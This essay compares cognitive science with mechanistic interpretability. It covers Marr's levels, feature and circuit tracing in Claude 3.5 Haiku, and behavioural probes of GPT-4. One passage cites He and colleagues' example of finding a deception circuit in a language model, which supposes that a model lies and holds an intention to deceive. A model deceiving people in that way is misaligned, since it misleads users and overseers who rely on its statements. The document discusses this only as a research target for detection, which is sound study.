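# Cognitive Science and Mechanistic Interpretability: What the Study of Minds and the Study of Neural Networks Can Learn from Each Other

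## What cognitive science and mechanistic interpretability are

Cognitive science is the study of minds as systems that process information. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger line of research in artificial intelligence (AI). It tries to explain what an artificial neural network does by finding the internal parts and processes that produce its behaviour. Evolution and experience shape a brain, and an automatic training procedure shapes a network, but none of these processes produces a description of how the result works. Some researchers have concluded that interpreting networks is itself a kind of cognitive science.

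### Cognitive science and its origins

Six disciplines contribute to cognitive science: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996), they share the hypothesis that thinking is best understood as a set of representations and the computational procedures that operate on them. A representation is something inside the system that stands for something else. For example, someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head must hold the two numbers in some form and take them through some series of steps. Psychologists can investigate that form and those steps by timing people's answers and recording their mistakes. They use such data to build cognitive models, which are theories of a mental process precise enough to predict behaviour, often written as computer programs. Cognitive neuroscientists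 also study the brain by recording single neurons in animals with electrodes, scanning people's brains during a task, and examining what people can no longer do after a stroke.

American experimental psychologists avoided theories of this kind for several decades. Watson's *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), the founding statement of behaviourism, set psychology the goal of "the prediction and control of behavior". Behaviourists argued that because mental events are private, an objective science must study only the stimuli an organism receives and its responses. In *The cognitive revolution* (2003), George Miller recalled that at Harvard in the early 1940s he learned to write "discrimination" instead of "perception" and "learning" instead of "memory".

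Miller changed his mind because of language. He had tried to build on Claude Shannon's information theory, which treats a text as a chain of symbols, each with a certain probability given the ones before it. The approach suited behaviourists, but Miller found that the probabilities revealed little about the mental processes that produced them. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed grammatical rules instead. Nobody can observe these rules, which are hypotheses about what goes on in a speaker's head, and behaviourists had ruled out such hypotheses. Miller dated the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their "logic machine" there, Chomsky presented the new grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. A group from IBM reported using the largest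 computer then available to test a theory of how neurons form working groups, so the field included simulated neurons from the start.

### How a network works

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum on after some simple adjustment, such as replacing negative values with zero:

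output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The units are arranged in layers, with hidden layers between an input layer and an output layer. The idea is older than cognitive science. Millière (2024) recounts in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of such units can in principle compute any logical function. A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

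Engineers choose a neural network's layout and a way of scoring its errors, but training sets the weights, which start out random. For each batch of examples, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds the network performs the task, and the weights are the only record of how it does so. The AI company Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

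A language model is first trained to predict the next token of a text. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to give the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017.

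To complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the program first splits it into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Each token's residual stream starts as this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. The sum stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels part of it.

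Two sorts of layer alternate. The layers of ordinary units, known as MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"), process each token's stream separately. Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds the following to the stream of token number i:

O · (aᵢ₁Vx₁ + aᵢ₂Vx₂ + … + aᵢᵢVxᵢ)

Each x is the residual stream of one token, from the first token through token i. The a's are proportions that sum to one and fix how much the head takes from each token. V and O are tables of weights. V determines what the head takes from a stream, and O determines how the head adds it to token i's stream. The head computes the proportions separately, by comparing streams, so where it takes information from is independent of what it takes.

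The model predicts the next token of the Dallas sentence from the stream of the last token, "is", which starts with no information about Dallas or capitals. Attention heads bring in information from the earlier words, and MLP layers compute with it. After the last layer, a table of weights turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly predicts "Austin". To write more, the program appends the new token and repeats the computation.

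In one sense this account is complete. However, someone with the weights and enough time could do all the arithmetic by hand and still have no idea why the answer was Austin.

### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do. Its basic vocabulary comes from work on vision at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual units in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They proposed that networks consist of features and circuits, but called the proposal speculative.

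A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the network represents. It corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If a layer has 500 units, their activations at any moment define a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the point's distance along a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present. In the easiest case, the direction lines up with a single unit, and a researcher can say that this unit detects curves or dog heads.

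A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one unit in the middle layers of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights show that window detectors in the previous layer excite it from the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it from the lower part. The next layer, however, spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. This is a case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

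Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's decision and were then the usual way of interpreting vision networks. Some of his group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language. Elhage and colleagues began with toy transformers that had no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, and found a circuit in them that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. A head in the first layer adds to each token's stream a record of which token came before it. A head in the second layer uses that record to find the token that followed "Barack" last time, and raises the score of "Obama". Elhage and colleagues called these second-layer heads induction heads. A transformer with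 a single attention layer cannot have them, because they need the record from an earlier layer.

Other researchers had been looking inside neural networks for language since about 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented the earlier researchers' methods. They also identify four current meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest requires evidence that an internal part causes the output, while the loosest covers all interpretability research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts two approaches. One is to take a network apart and then work out what each piece does, and the other is to start with a list of concepts and search for pieces that match them.

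By 2025, researchers were applying these tools to commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the Dallas sentence. They first trained a stand-in for the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it represents activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, in this case 30 million features. They then worked out which features drove which others on this sentence. Features for Dallas drove features for Texas, and features for "capital" drove features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features both drove features that promote the word "Austin".

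The trace ran through a stand-in, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude, and the researchers tested it by suppressing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. These results are good evidence for the outline of the circuit. The evidence for the details is weaker, because the stand-in copies the model imperfectly and the method takes the attention proportions as given, so it cannot explain why an attention head drew on one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

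### Marr's three levels of analysis

Someone could describe the same episode by saying that Claude names capitals, by listing the steps from Dallas to Austin, or by giving the weights. In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, separated such descriptions into three levels. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

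Marr's own example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition. Marr's reason, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, was that shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier rings up the items, and expectations like this correspond to the laws of arithmetic. The usual algorithm represents prices as decimal digits, adds the rightmost column first and carries. The implementation is toothed wheels in an old register and transistors in a new one.

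A person who adds 36 and 59 is solving the same problem as the register. The person may carry digits, as the register does, or may add 60 to 36 and subtract 1. Both procedures give 95, so the answer alone does not show which one the person used, though the time taken and the typical mistakes might. The implementation here is neurons and the signals that pass between them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also gives 95. Anthropic found that the model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that determines its last digit exactly, and combines their results to get the answer. The network therefore matches the register at the computational level but differs from it at the algorithmic level.

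What counts as implementation in a network is less settled. Ku and colleagues put artificial units and their circuits at this level, as the counterparts of neurons. Keller and Eisenmann mean the computer hardware, which engineers understand very well, and they add that the transformer's sequence of matrix multiplications is also fully specified. Knowing all this does not answer Marr's questions about language models, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. One can always call the vectors the representations and the whole computation the algorithm, but this is trivial because it leaves open what the vectors stand for and what procedure the training produced.

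An analysis at the computational level can also go wrong by misidentifying the problem a system was trained to solve. Claude's developers trained it to predict text rather than to add, and the difference can show in its behavior. Ku and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. For a system built to count, the two cases should be about equally hard.

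### Predicting a system and explaining it

*Embers of Autoregression* predicted this sort of result for its counting experiment without examining the network's internals. It predicted from the training objective that language models would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text. Prediction from the outside, which would have satisfied Watson, can evidently get quite far.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, on which a mechanism performs its function by virtue of its parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised. A mechanistic explanation has to describe these things, but an accurate prediction can be made without them. A tide table, for example, predicts high water to the minute without mentioning the moon. Chomsky made a similar point when he remarked, according to Miller, that defining psychology as the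 science of behaviour was like defining physics as the science of reading meters.

There are two obvious explanations for how the model completed the Dallas sentence correctly. It may have memorised the ending from the same sentence, or a very similar one, in its training data, or it may have first arrived at Texas and then at the capital of Texas. Both explanations predict "Austin", so checking the answer can't distinguish them, but they predict different results if someone alters the middle of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, leaving the words of the Dallas sentence unchanged. The model answered "Sacramento", which the two-step explanation predicts and a memorised ending gives no reason to expect. The traces also contained a shortcut running alongside the two steps, so the memorisation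 explanation was partly right.

Explanations of this sort let us predict the effects of interventions nobody has tried. Olah and colleagues' test for understanding a circuit is whether a person can predict what will change if someone edits its weights. They also conceded that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about what a whole network does. Someone who understood the car detector perfectly still could not say how InceptionV1 would label a particular photograph. The network's past labels for similar photographs would be a better guide.

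## The argument that interpreting networks is a kind of cognitive science

The case for treating interpretability as a kind of cognitive science rests on the two fields having the same task. It does not require that networks think, or that they work the way brains do. With its steps written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody designed a brain or a trained network part by part.
2. Researchers know a good deal about the parts of each (neurons and synapses, or units and weights) but do not know what procedure the parts carry out.
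3. Researchers in both fields want a description that lies between the wiring and the behaviour, one that states what the system represents and what steps it takes.
4. Such a description exists.
5. So interpreting a network is the same kind of inquiry as explaining a mind, and each field can use the other's methods and learn from its mistakes.

Few people dispute the first premise. Ku and colleagues point out that computer scientists are in the unfamiliar position of not understanding what they have built. Cognitive scientists have been studying systems they do not fully understand for about seventy years. It is also not unusual to know a system's parts without knowing the procedure it follows. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that the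 map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

A sceptic should attack the fourth premise, because a network's billions of weights could in principle give the right answers without having any shorter description. The interpretability researcher Eric Michaud argued in April 2026 that assuming a shorter description exists should be no more controversial than cognitive science itself. Someone who accepts that a person adding 36 and 59 either carries digits or rounds up has already accepted a level of description between neurons and answers, and needs a reason to deny that networks have one too.

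This parity argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the matter. A sceptic could reject the assumption for brains too, as Watson did, or say that evolution gives brains an orderly organisation that training does not give networks. Even if a description exists, it might be too long for anyone to use. The evidence so far is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which suggests that some behaviours have a usable description but leaves open whether the others do.

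### What each version would import

Davies and Khakzar want interpretability researchers to break with behaviourism, as psychologists did. They consider a method behaviourist if it explains a network's output by the input alone. Saliency maps do this, and so do counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change in an input for the network to give a different output. A rejected loan applicant might learn, for instance, that a higher income would have led to approval. Davies and Khakzar would also ask what properties the network represents internally and what operations it performs on them. They keep these two questions separate because answering one may not answer the other. For example, a classifier that can read parts of speech from a model's activations shows that the information is there, but not whether or how the model uses it.

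The comparison with behaviourism is a little unfair to the older methods. Behaviourists refused on principle to explain behaviour by internal mental processes, whereas the researchers who made saliency maps had no such objection to studying a network's internals. Davies and Khakzar themselves want to keep explanations of single outputs, particularly in fields such as healthcare, where people need to know why a network gave a particular result.

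In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) propose that interpretability borrow a stricter standard of explanation from cognitive neuroscience. They complain that many interpretability researchers find a part of a network that affects some behaviour and stop there. Neuroscientists studying speech were once in a similar position. They had long known which brain circuits were involved, but they understood much better what each structure contributed once they had proposed a series of computational steps for the circuits to carry out.

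Vilas and colleagues work through the example of factual recall. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The capacity to explain is then:

(subject, relation, ?) → attribute

One candidate procedure for naming the capital of France raises the score of every attribute associated with France, with capitals, or with the two together. It then adds up the scores and picks the highest, so Paris scores higher than Lyon or Rome. The network needs a way to get from a subject to its attributes, and Vilas and colleagues suggest that pairs of vectors in the MLP layers provide it. In each pair, one vector, the key, responds to a pattern such as "France", and the other, the value, raises the scores of the attributes associated with that pattern.

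This proposal makes falsifiable predictions. Some vectors in an MLP layer's first weight matrix should respond strongly to the subject's tokens, and the corresponding vectors in its second matrix should promote that subject's attributes. The predictions should differ for an untrained network. Vilas and colleagues also want researchers to ask how likely their method would be to show that a mechanism was absent if it were.

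Researchers studying factual recall traced factual information to the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work found that this location was a poor guide to where to intervene to change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers misjudged what those layers do because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model produced its answer.

He and colleagues call for work at all of Marr's levels, since most interpretability research has concentrated on the physical parts. In their example, someone looking for a deception circuit in a language model first needs a definition of lying that can apply to a model, and a record of the conditions in which the model lies. The next step is to find out how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and whether it has one procedure for deceiving or several. After that comes the question of which heads and units carry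 out the procedure. He and colleagues think researchers have mostly worked on this last question and neglected the definition.

The levels are harder to separate in practice. Vision networks trained to recognise objects rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. He et al. observe that one could say the network solves the same problem as human vision by a different procedure, but one could equally say that it solves a different problem, recognising things by texture. Often nothing determines which description is right, and researchers who use the levels have to accept that ambiguity.

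Ku and colleagues also want work at every level, but they place more emphasis on psychologists' experiments. This is partly because companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outsiders can study those models only through their behaviour, much as psychologists studied people before they could record from brains. Research on neurons and circuits has struggled to explain higher cognition in the brain, and Ku and colleagues think the progress of similar research on networks may help to show why.

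Budding and Zednik (2024) argue in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* that interpretability researchers should borrow cognitive models from cognitive science to help establish trust in AI systems. A bank should not trust a credit-scoring system unless it can predict that the system will treat women and men equally. A carmaker needs to know where to intervene if a vision system fails to detect cyclists. Existing methods tend to help with either prediction or intervention, but not both. LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple linear formula to a network's behaviour around a single input. The formula can predict the effects of small changes to that input, but the network may compute its output very differently, so the formula may not show where to intervene. Generating an image that strongly excites one unit gives the carmaker a possible place to intervene, but reveals little about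 how the whole system will behave on the road.

A good cognitive model has to fit both the behaviour and the internal workings of the system it describes. Budding and Zednik illustrate this with causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple description matches what a network does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers hypothesise that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal. They look for a place in the network that seems to hold the subtotal. For 2, 3 and 4, the subtotal is 5 and the answer is 9. For 6, 1 and 5, the subtotal is 7. If they copy the activations at that place from the second run into the first, and the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 7 + 4 = 11. If the place held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the answer would be 2 + 6 = 8.

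The hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis. There are few ways to add three numbers, but there may be an enormous number of ways to predict the next word. Budding and Zednik suggest starting from algorithms that engineers already use for similar tasks, which is how psychologists arrived at some of their theories. They leave open whether this will be enough for large models.

### Why networks are easier to study

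These proposals all assume that what helped with brains will help with networks, so it matters how alike the two are as objects of study. In some ways networks are far easier to study. Chris Olah listed their advantages in a rough note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), where he admits he knows little about neuroscience.

A neuroscientist can record from only some of a brain's neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can show the animal only so many stimuli. Someone studying an artificial neural network can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and return later to the same unchanged units. They can also read the network's weights, which show how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, information that even a complete map of a brain's connections would lack.

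Researchers can also share exact copies of a network. Olah and his collaborators all know the car detector in InceptionV1 as unit 4c:447, and anyone with the network can examine it. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in an animal soon loses access to it, and nobody else can study it. Experimenters can switch off any unit in a network, set it to any value or change individual weights. In one case, researchers rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it into the original. Olah adds that researchers who study networks don't have to decide whether an experiment justifies an animal's suffering, although networks themselves might at some point deserve moral consideration.

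Large language models lack one advantage on the list, a small number of distinct units. Many units in a vision network are copies of one another that apply the same weights to different parts of the image. Olah estimated that InceptionV1's early visual layers have about 1,000 distinct units, while V1, an early visual area of the human brain, has about 150 million neurons. A small team can study a thousand units one by one, but large language models have millions. Having exact copies of a model is also less useful than it was, because companies keep replacing their models. Davies and Khakzar point out that whenever researchers train a new sparse autoencoder, they have to interpret its features again.

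Even so, this access is a reason not to adopt all of neuroscientists' pessimism. Where they failed because they could not measure or intervene, their failures are weak evidence about networks. Some failures had other causes, though. The Transmitter's *Trading places* likens mechanistic interpretability to connectomics, the mapping of a brain's connections. Vilas and colleagues consider connectomics a disappointing way to explain cognition, because neural circuits rarely correspond one to one with cognitive functions and because nobody can search such a large map without assumptions about what to look for. Access to every weight removes neither problem. Research on a microprocessor whose wiring was fully known supports the same conclusion.

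### Which inferences the differences weaken

Brains and networks also differ in what they are made of and how they came about. Which of these differences matter depends on the conclusion being drawn.

An artificial unit only does simple arithmetic, whereas a biological neuron is a cell with its own chemistry and may respond differently to repeats of the same stimulus. Chemicals called neuromodulators can also make one circuit do different jobs at different times. He et al. think these differences may affect how well Marr's levels fit artificial networks. Biology can carry out a given procedure in many ways, so the procedure is easy to distinguish from its physical form. That distinction may be harder to draw in an artificial network because its units are so simple.

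A language model also has no body or senses, but its judgements can still resemble a person's. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers asked GPT-4 how similar various colours are, its ratings fitted an arrangement like the human colour wheel. GPT-3 rated musical tones as less similar the further apart they were, except that similarity rose again at the octave, as it does for people. Neither model had ever seen a colour or heard a note, so they presumably picked up these patterns from what people have written. A match between a model's judgements and a person's is therefore weak evidence that the same process produced them. It is just as unsafe to argue that a system without eyes cannot represent how colours are related.

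Brains and networks also develop differently. Evolution and growth give a brain much of its structure before it has learned anything, whereas a network starts from random weights. Researchers still debate whether brains learn by anything like backpropagation. According to He and colleagues, brains may end up more modular than networks if neurons adjust their connections using mostly local signals. A function with its own region in the brain might then be spread across an entire network. That possibility weakens any inference from the effects of brain damage in patients to the effects of ablation in a model. Vilas and colleagues also warn about explanations that appeal to evolution or to the goals of learning, since neither idea transfers easily to artificial systems.

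People can learn from very few examples, while a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read. A psychologist who designs a test of ability for people can assume a roughly human history of learning, so the same test may measure something else in a network. Vilas and colleagues discuss a network that sorts pictures of animals from pictures of other things. A high score doesn't show whether the network has an abstract representation of animals or relies on something that happens to appear with them in the training photographs, such as grass.

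Finally, signals in the brain travel backwards as well as forwards. Neuroscientists think that people recognise a simple object in the centre of their view mostly through a single forward sweep, but use backward, or recurrent, connections when the object is partly hidden. A standard transformer runs its layers once, in order, for each new token, so the result can get back to the early layers only through the token that the program appends to the text. This complicates inferences from timing. If a person takes longer over one sum than another, the slower sum probably needed more steps. A transformer puts each token through the same layers however hard the sum is, so the closest counterpart to response time is the amount of text a model writes before it answers.

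Most of this counts against carrying findings from one kind of system to the other. It does less to weaken the case for shared standards of evidence, because researchers can ask whether a test would have exposed a missing mechanism in a brain, a transformer or a simpler machine such as a cash register.

### Earlier research on language models

A different objection is that interpretability researchers neglected natural language processing (NLP), a field closer to their own than cognitive science. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how NLP researchers had been decoding activations, analysing single units and studying attention heads for years before Olah's group at Anthropic turned to language in 2021. The NLP researchers had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. They had already argued about correlation and causation, and had introduced controls after finding that some decoding methods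 seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

Many people in the newer community came from outside the field, shared their work on blogs and forums, and did not know about any of this earlier work. One popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied the technique to networks in 2020. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained publicly that a new paper ignored about five years of work on its subject.

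The objection seems right about statistical controls. By 2019 a newcomer could have read about the pitfalls of decoding in papers on language models, without an analogy to brains. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also give the newer community credit. Circuits were a departure in vision research. The work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together, which went beyond earlier descriptions of individual heads. The newcomers also brought energy and money to the whole field.

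The earlier researchers drew on the study of the mind too. They used linguistics to analyse models, and they sometimes had Marr's levels in mind when they wrote about mechanisms. Their papers also do not answer the complaint that finding a part is not the same as explaining what it does. Vilas and colleagues include one of the two 2020 studies that first applied activation patching to networks among their examples of work with that gap.

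## Evidence from behaviour and self-report

Psychologists have learned much of what they know about mental procedures from behaviour. They observe the same behaviour as the behaviourists did, but use it to infer hidden steps. The basic tool is a pair of questions that differ in only one respect. If people do worse on one of them, the difference must matter to the procedure they are using, and this is evidence against any theory that predicts it shouldn't. Mistakes can also help identify the procedure. A child who answers 85 to 36 + 59 has probably forgotten to carry, while a child who answers 2,124 has multiplied.

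Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of experiment. People remember questions they have already answered, but Holtzman and Tan (2025) point out in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that an experimenter can return to the same model, change one detail and see whether the response changes. They think this kind of work has taught researchers more about language models than interpretability has, because interpretability has mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. They suggest that if we met intelligent aliens, playing cards with them would teach us things we would struggle to learn from dissection.

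### Predicting errors from the training task

There are too many possible pairs of questions to try them all. Researchers can narrow the search with rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed around 1990. They work out how a system should behave given its goal, environment and computational limits. For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, while scrub jays rely less on buried food. Nutcrackers should therefore have better spatial memories than scrub jays, and experiments have found that they do.

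McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied the same reasoning to language models. The goal here is to predict the next word, the environment is Internet text, and the limits are those of a transformer. They expected probable answers to be easier, as in the letter-counting experiment, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. The argument uses Bayes' rule:

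P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But a network learns the cipher imperfectly. If it favours the correct decoding over a wrong one by ten to one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more probable as English, the wrong answer wins by ten to one. McCoy and colleagues claim that the problem models have to solve has this form, not that models calculate the two factors.

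To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words in each sentence. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The cipher works the same way on both versions, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. When it had to reverse the order of the words in a sequence, it got 97% of the probable sequences and 53% of the improbable ones right.

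GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It was much better at a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which people use online to hide spoilers, than at one that shifts each letter by 2.

One message, in a cipher with the rare shift of 12, said that something had not been exactly planned from the beginning. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Miscounting letters would have produced gibberish, so a fluent sentence with little basis in the message suggests that GPT-4 was at least partly guessing what an English sentence of that shape might say. GPT-4 reads tokens rather than letters, but an inability to spell doesn't explain the mistake, because it correctly spelled 99.9% of the 1,000 words that McCoy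 and colleagues tested.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether training a model to reason would remove these effects. They repeated part of the study on o1, an OpenAI model that writes out a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The effect of rare tasks seemed to have almost disappeared, but o1's scores were so close to 100% that any difference would have been hard to see. When the researchers made an alphabetical sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did substantially worse in reverse order than in the usual order.

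The length of a model's hidden reasoning can also indicate how hard a task is, much as response time does for people. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% versus 100%), but it used far more tokens, which suggests that the second letters were harder.

Later researchers have continued to use the cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which generates written instructions for models to follow, improved accuracy most on the uncommon shifts, where models had been weakest. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses random strings of letters instead of encoded messages. All 26 shifts are equally plausible for these strings, so any consistent preference for one shift must come from the model.

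A weakness of rational analysis is that one can invent a purpose for almost any behaviour after the fact, a complaint biologists have long made about evolutionary explanations. Making predictions in advance helps. People who study networks can also change a network's environment and train it again, and the equivalent is rarely possible with animals. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* describes how Stephanie Chan, a researcher with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, investigated why language models can learn a new category from a few examples in the prompt. She suspected two properties of ordinary text: it contains many rare words, and a rare word that appears once in a document tends to appear there again. Chan trained networks from scratch on artificial data that varied in each property, and found that the two together were enough to produce the ability.

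### Two ways to add

All of this shows which differences a system is sensitive to. Identifying the procedure is harder, because different procedures can give the same answers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku solves the earlier example, 36 + 59, by two parallel paths rather than by the school method of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues found that on the path that estimates the sum, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

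This works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest such number is always the right answer. A system that estimates this well will give the same answer as the school method on every sum, so no number of its answers could show which method it used.

Even a mistake can fit both methods. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the answer someone gets by forgetting to carry. To tell the methods apart, an experimenter would need a sum with no carry, such as 31 + 42. A pupil who forgets to carry would still get 73, but a system with a bad estimate of 79 would answer 83. This only helps if the system makes mistakes and the experimenter has already thought of the other method. It seems unlikely that anyone would have proposed Haiku's method from its answers alone.

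Kantamneni and Tegmark describe another candidate mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward, and they propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock. On a clock with ten hours, moving nine hours on from 6 lands on 5. A single clock gives only a remainder, but as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains, several clocks of different sizes can together pick out one answer. Haiku's last-digit path may or may not be the same mechanism seen with different tools.

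The procedure matters because it affects what the system will do on questions nobody has tried. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone testing Haiku's arithmetic only through its behaviour would have had no particular reason to look at its bibliographies.

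### Clever horses and unfair tests

For more than a century, comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have argued about what behaviour shows. Their most famous cautionary tale is about Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans could no longer answer correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. Without realising it, people leaned forward slightly as he began to tap and straightened up when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when they straightened up.

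The British psychologist Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule for such cases in 1894. Morgan's canon forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. The rule leads to the right conclusion about Hans, but critics ask why the lower explanation should be more probable. In 2008 the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick suggested dropping the canon and withholding judgement until the evidence favours one explanation.

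Networks strengthen the critics' case, because it is often unclear which explanation is the lower one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a small network trained on a form of addition in which totals start again from zero after a fixed maximum. The network became internally simpler when it replaced its memorised examples with a general procedure, although memorising answers sounds more primitive than learning to add.

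Morgan worried about anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities where there are none. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes the opposite error, anthropofabulation, which is measuring other creatures against an exaggerated picture of human abilities. For instance, researchers have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas, and attributed the difference in scores to species. Buckner thinks critics of neural networks make a similar mistake when they complain that networks exploit loopholes in a scoring system or can't explain their decisions, and forget how often the same is true of people.

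One remedy is to distinguish competence from performance, as Chomsky did for language. A speaker who knows the grammar may still lose track of a long sentence because their memory fails. A model may likewise have an ability that a particular prompt doesn't bring out. McCoy and colleagues mostly gave GPT-4 bare questions without encouraging it to work step by step, so they claim only that some tasks are harder for it than others, not that it cannot do them. However, someone determined to defend a model could blame its every failure on performance. Buckner also warns that people can define a competence to suit themselves, and that when someone says a machine lacks "real" learning or "genuine" intelligence, the claim often depends entirely on the adjective.

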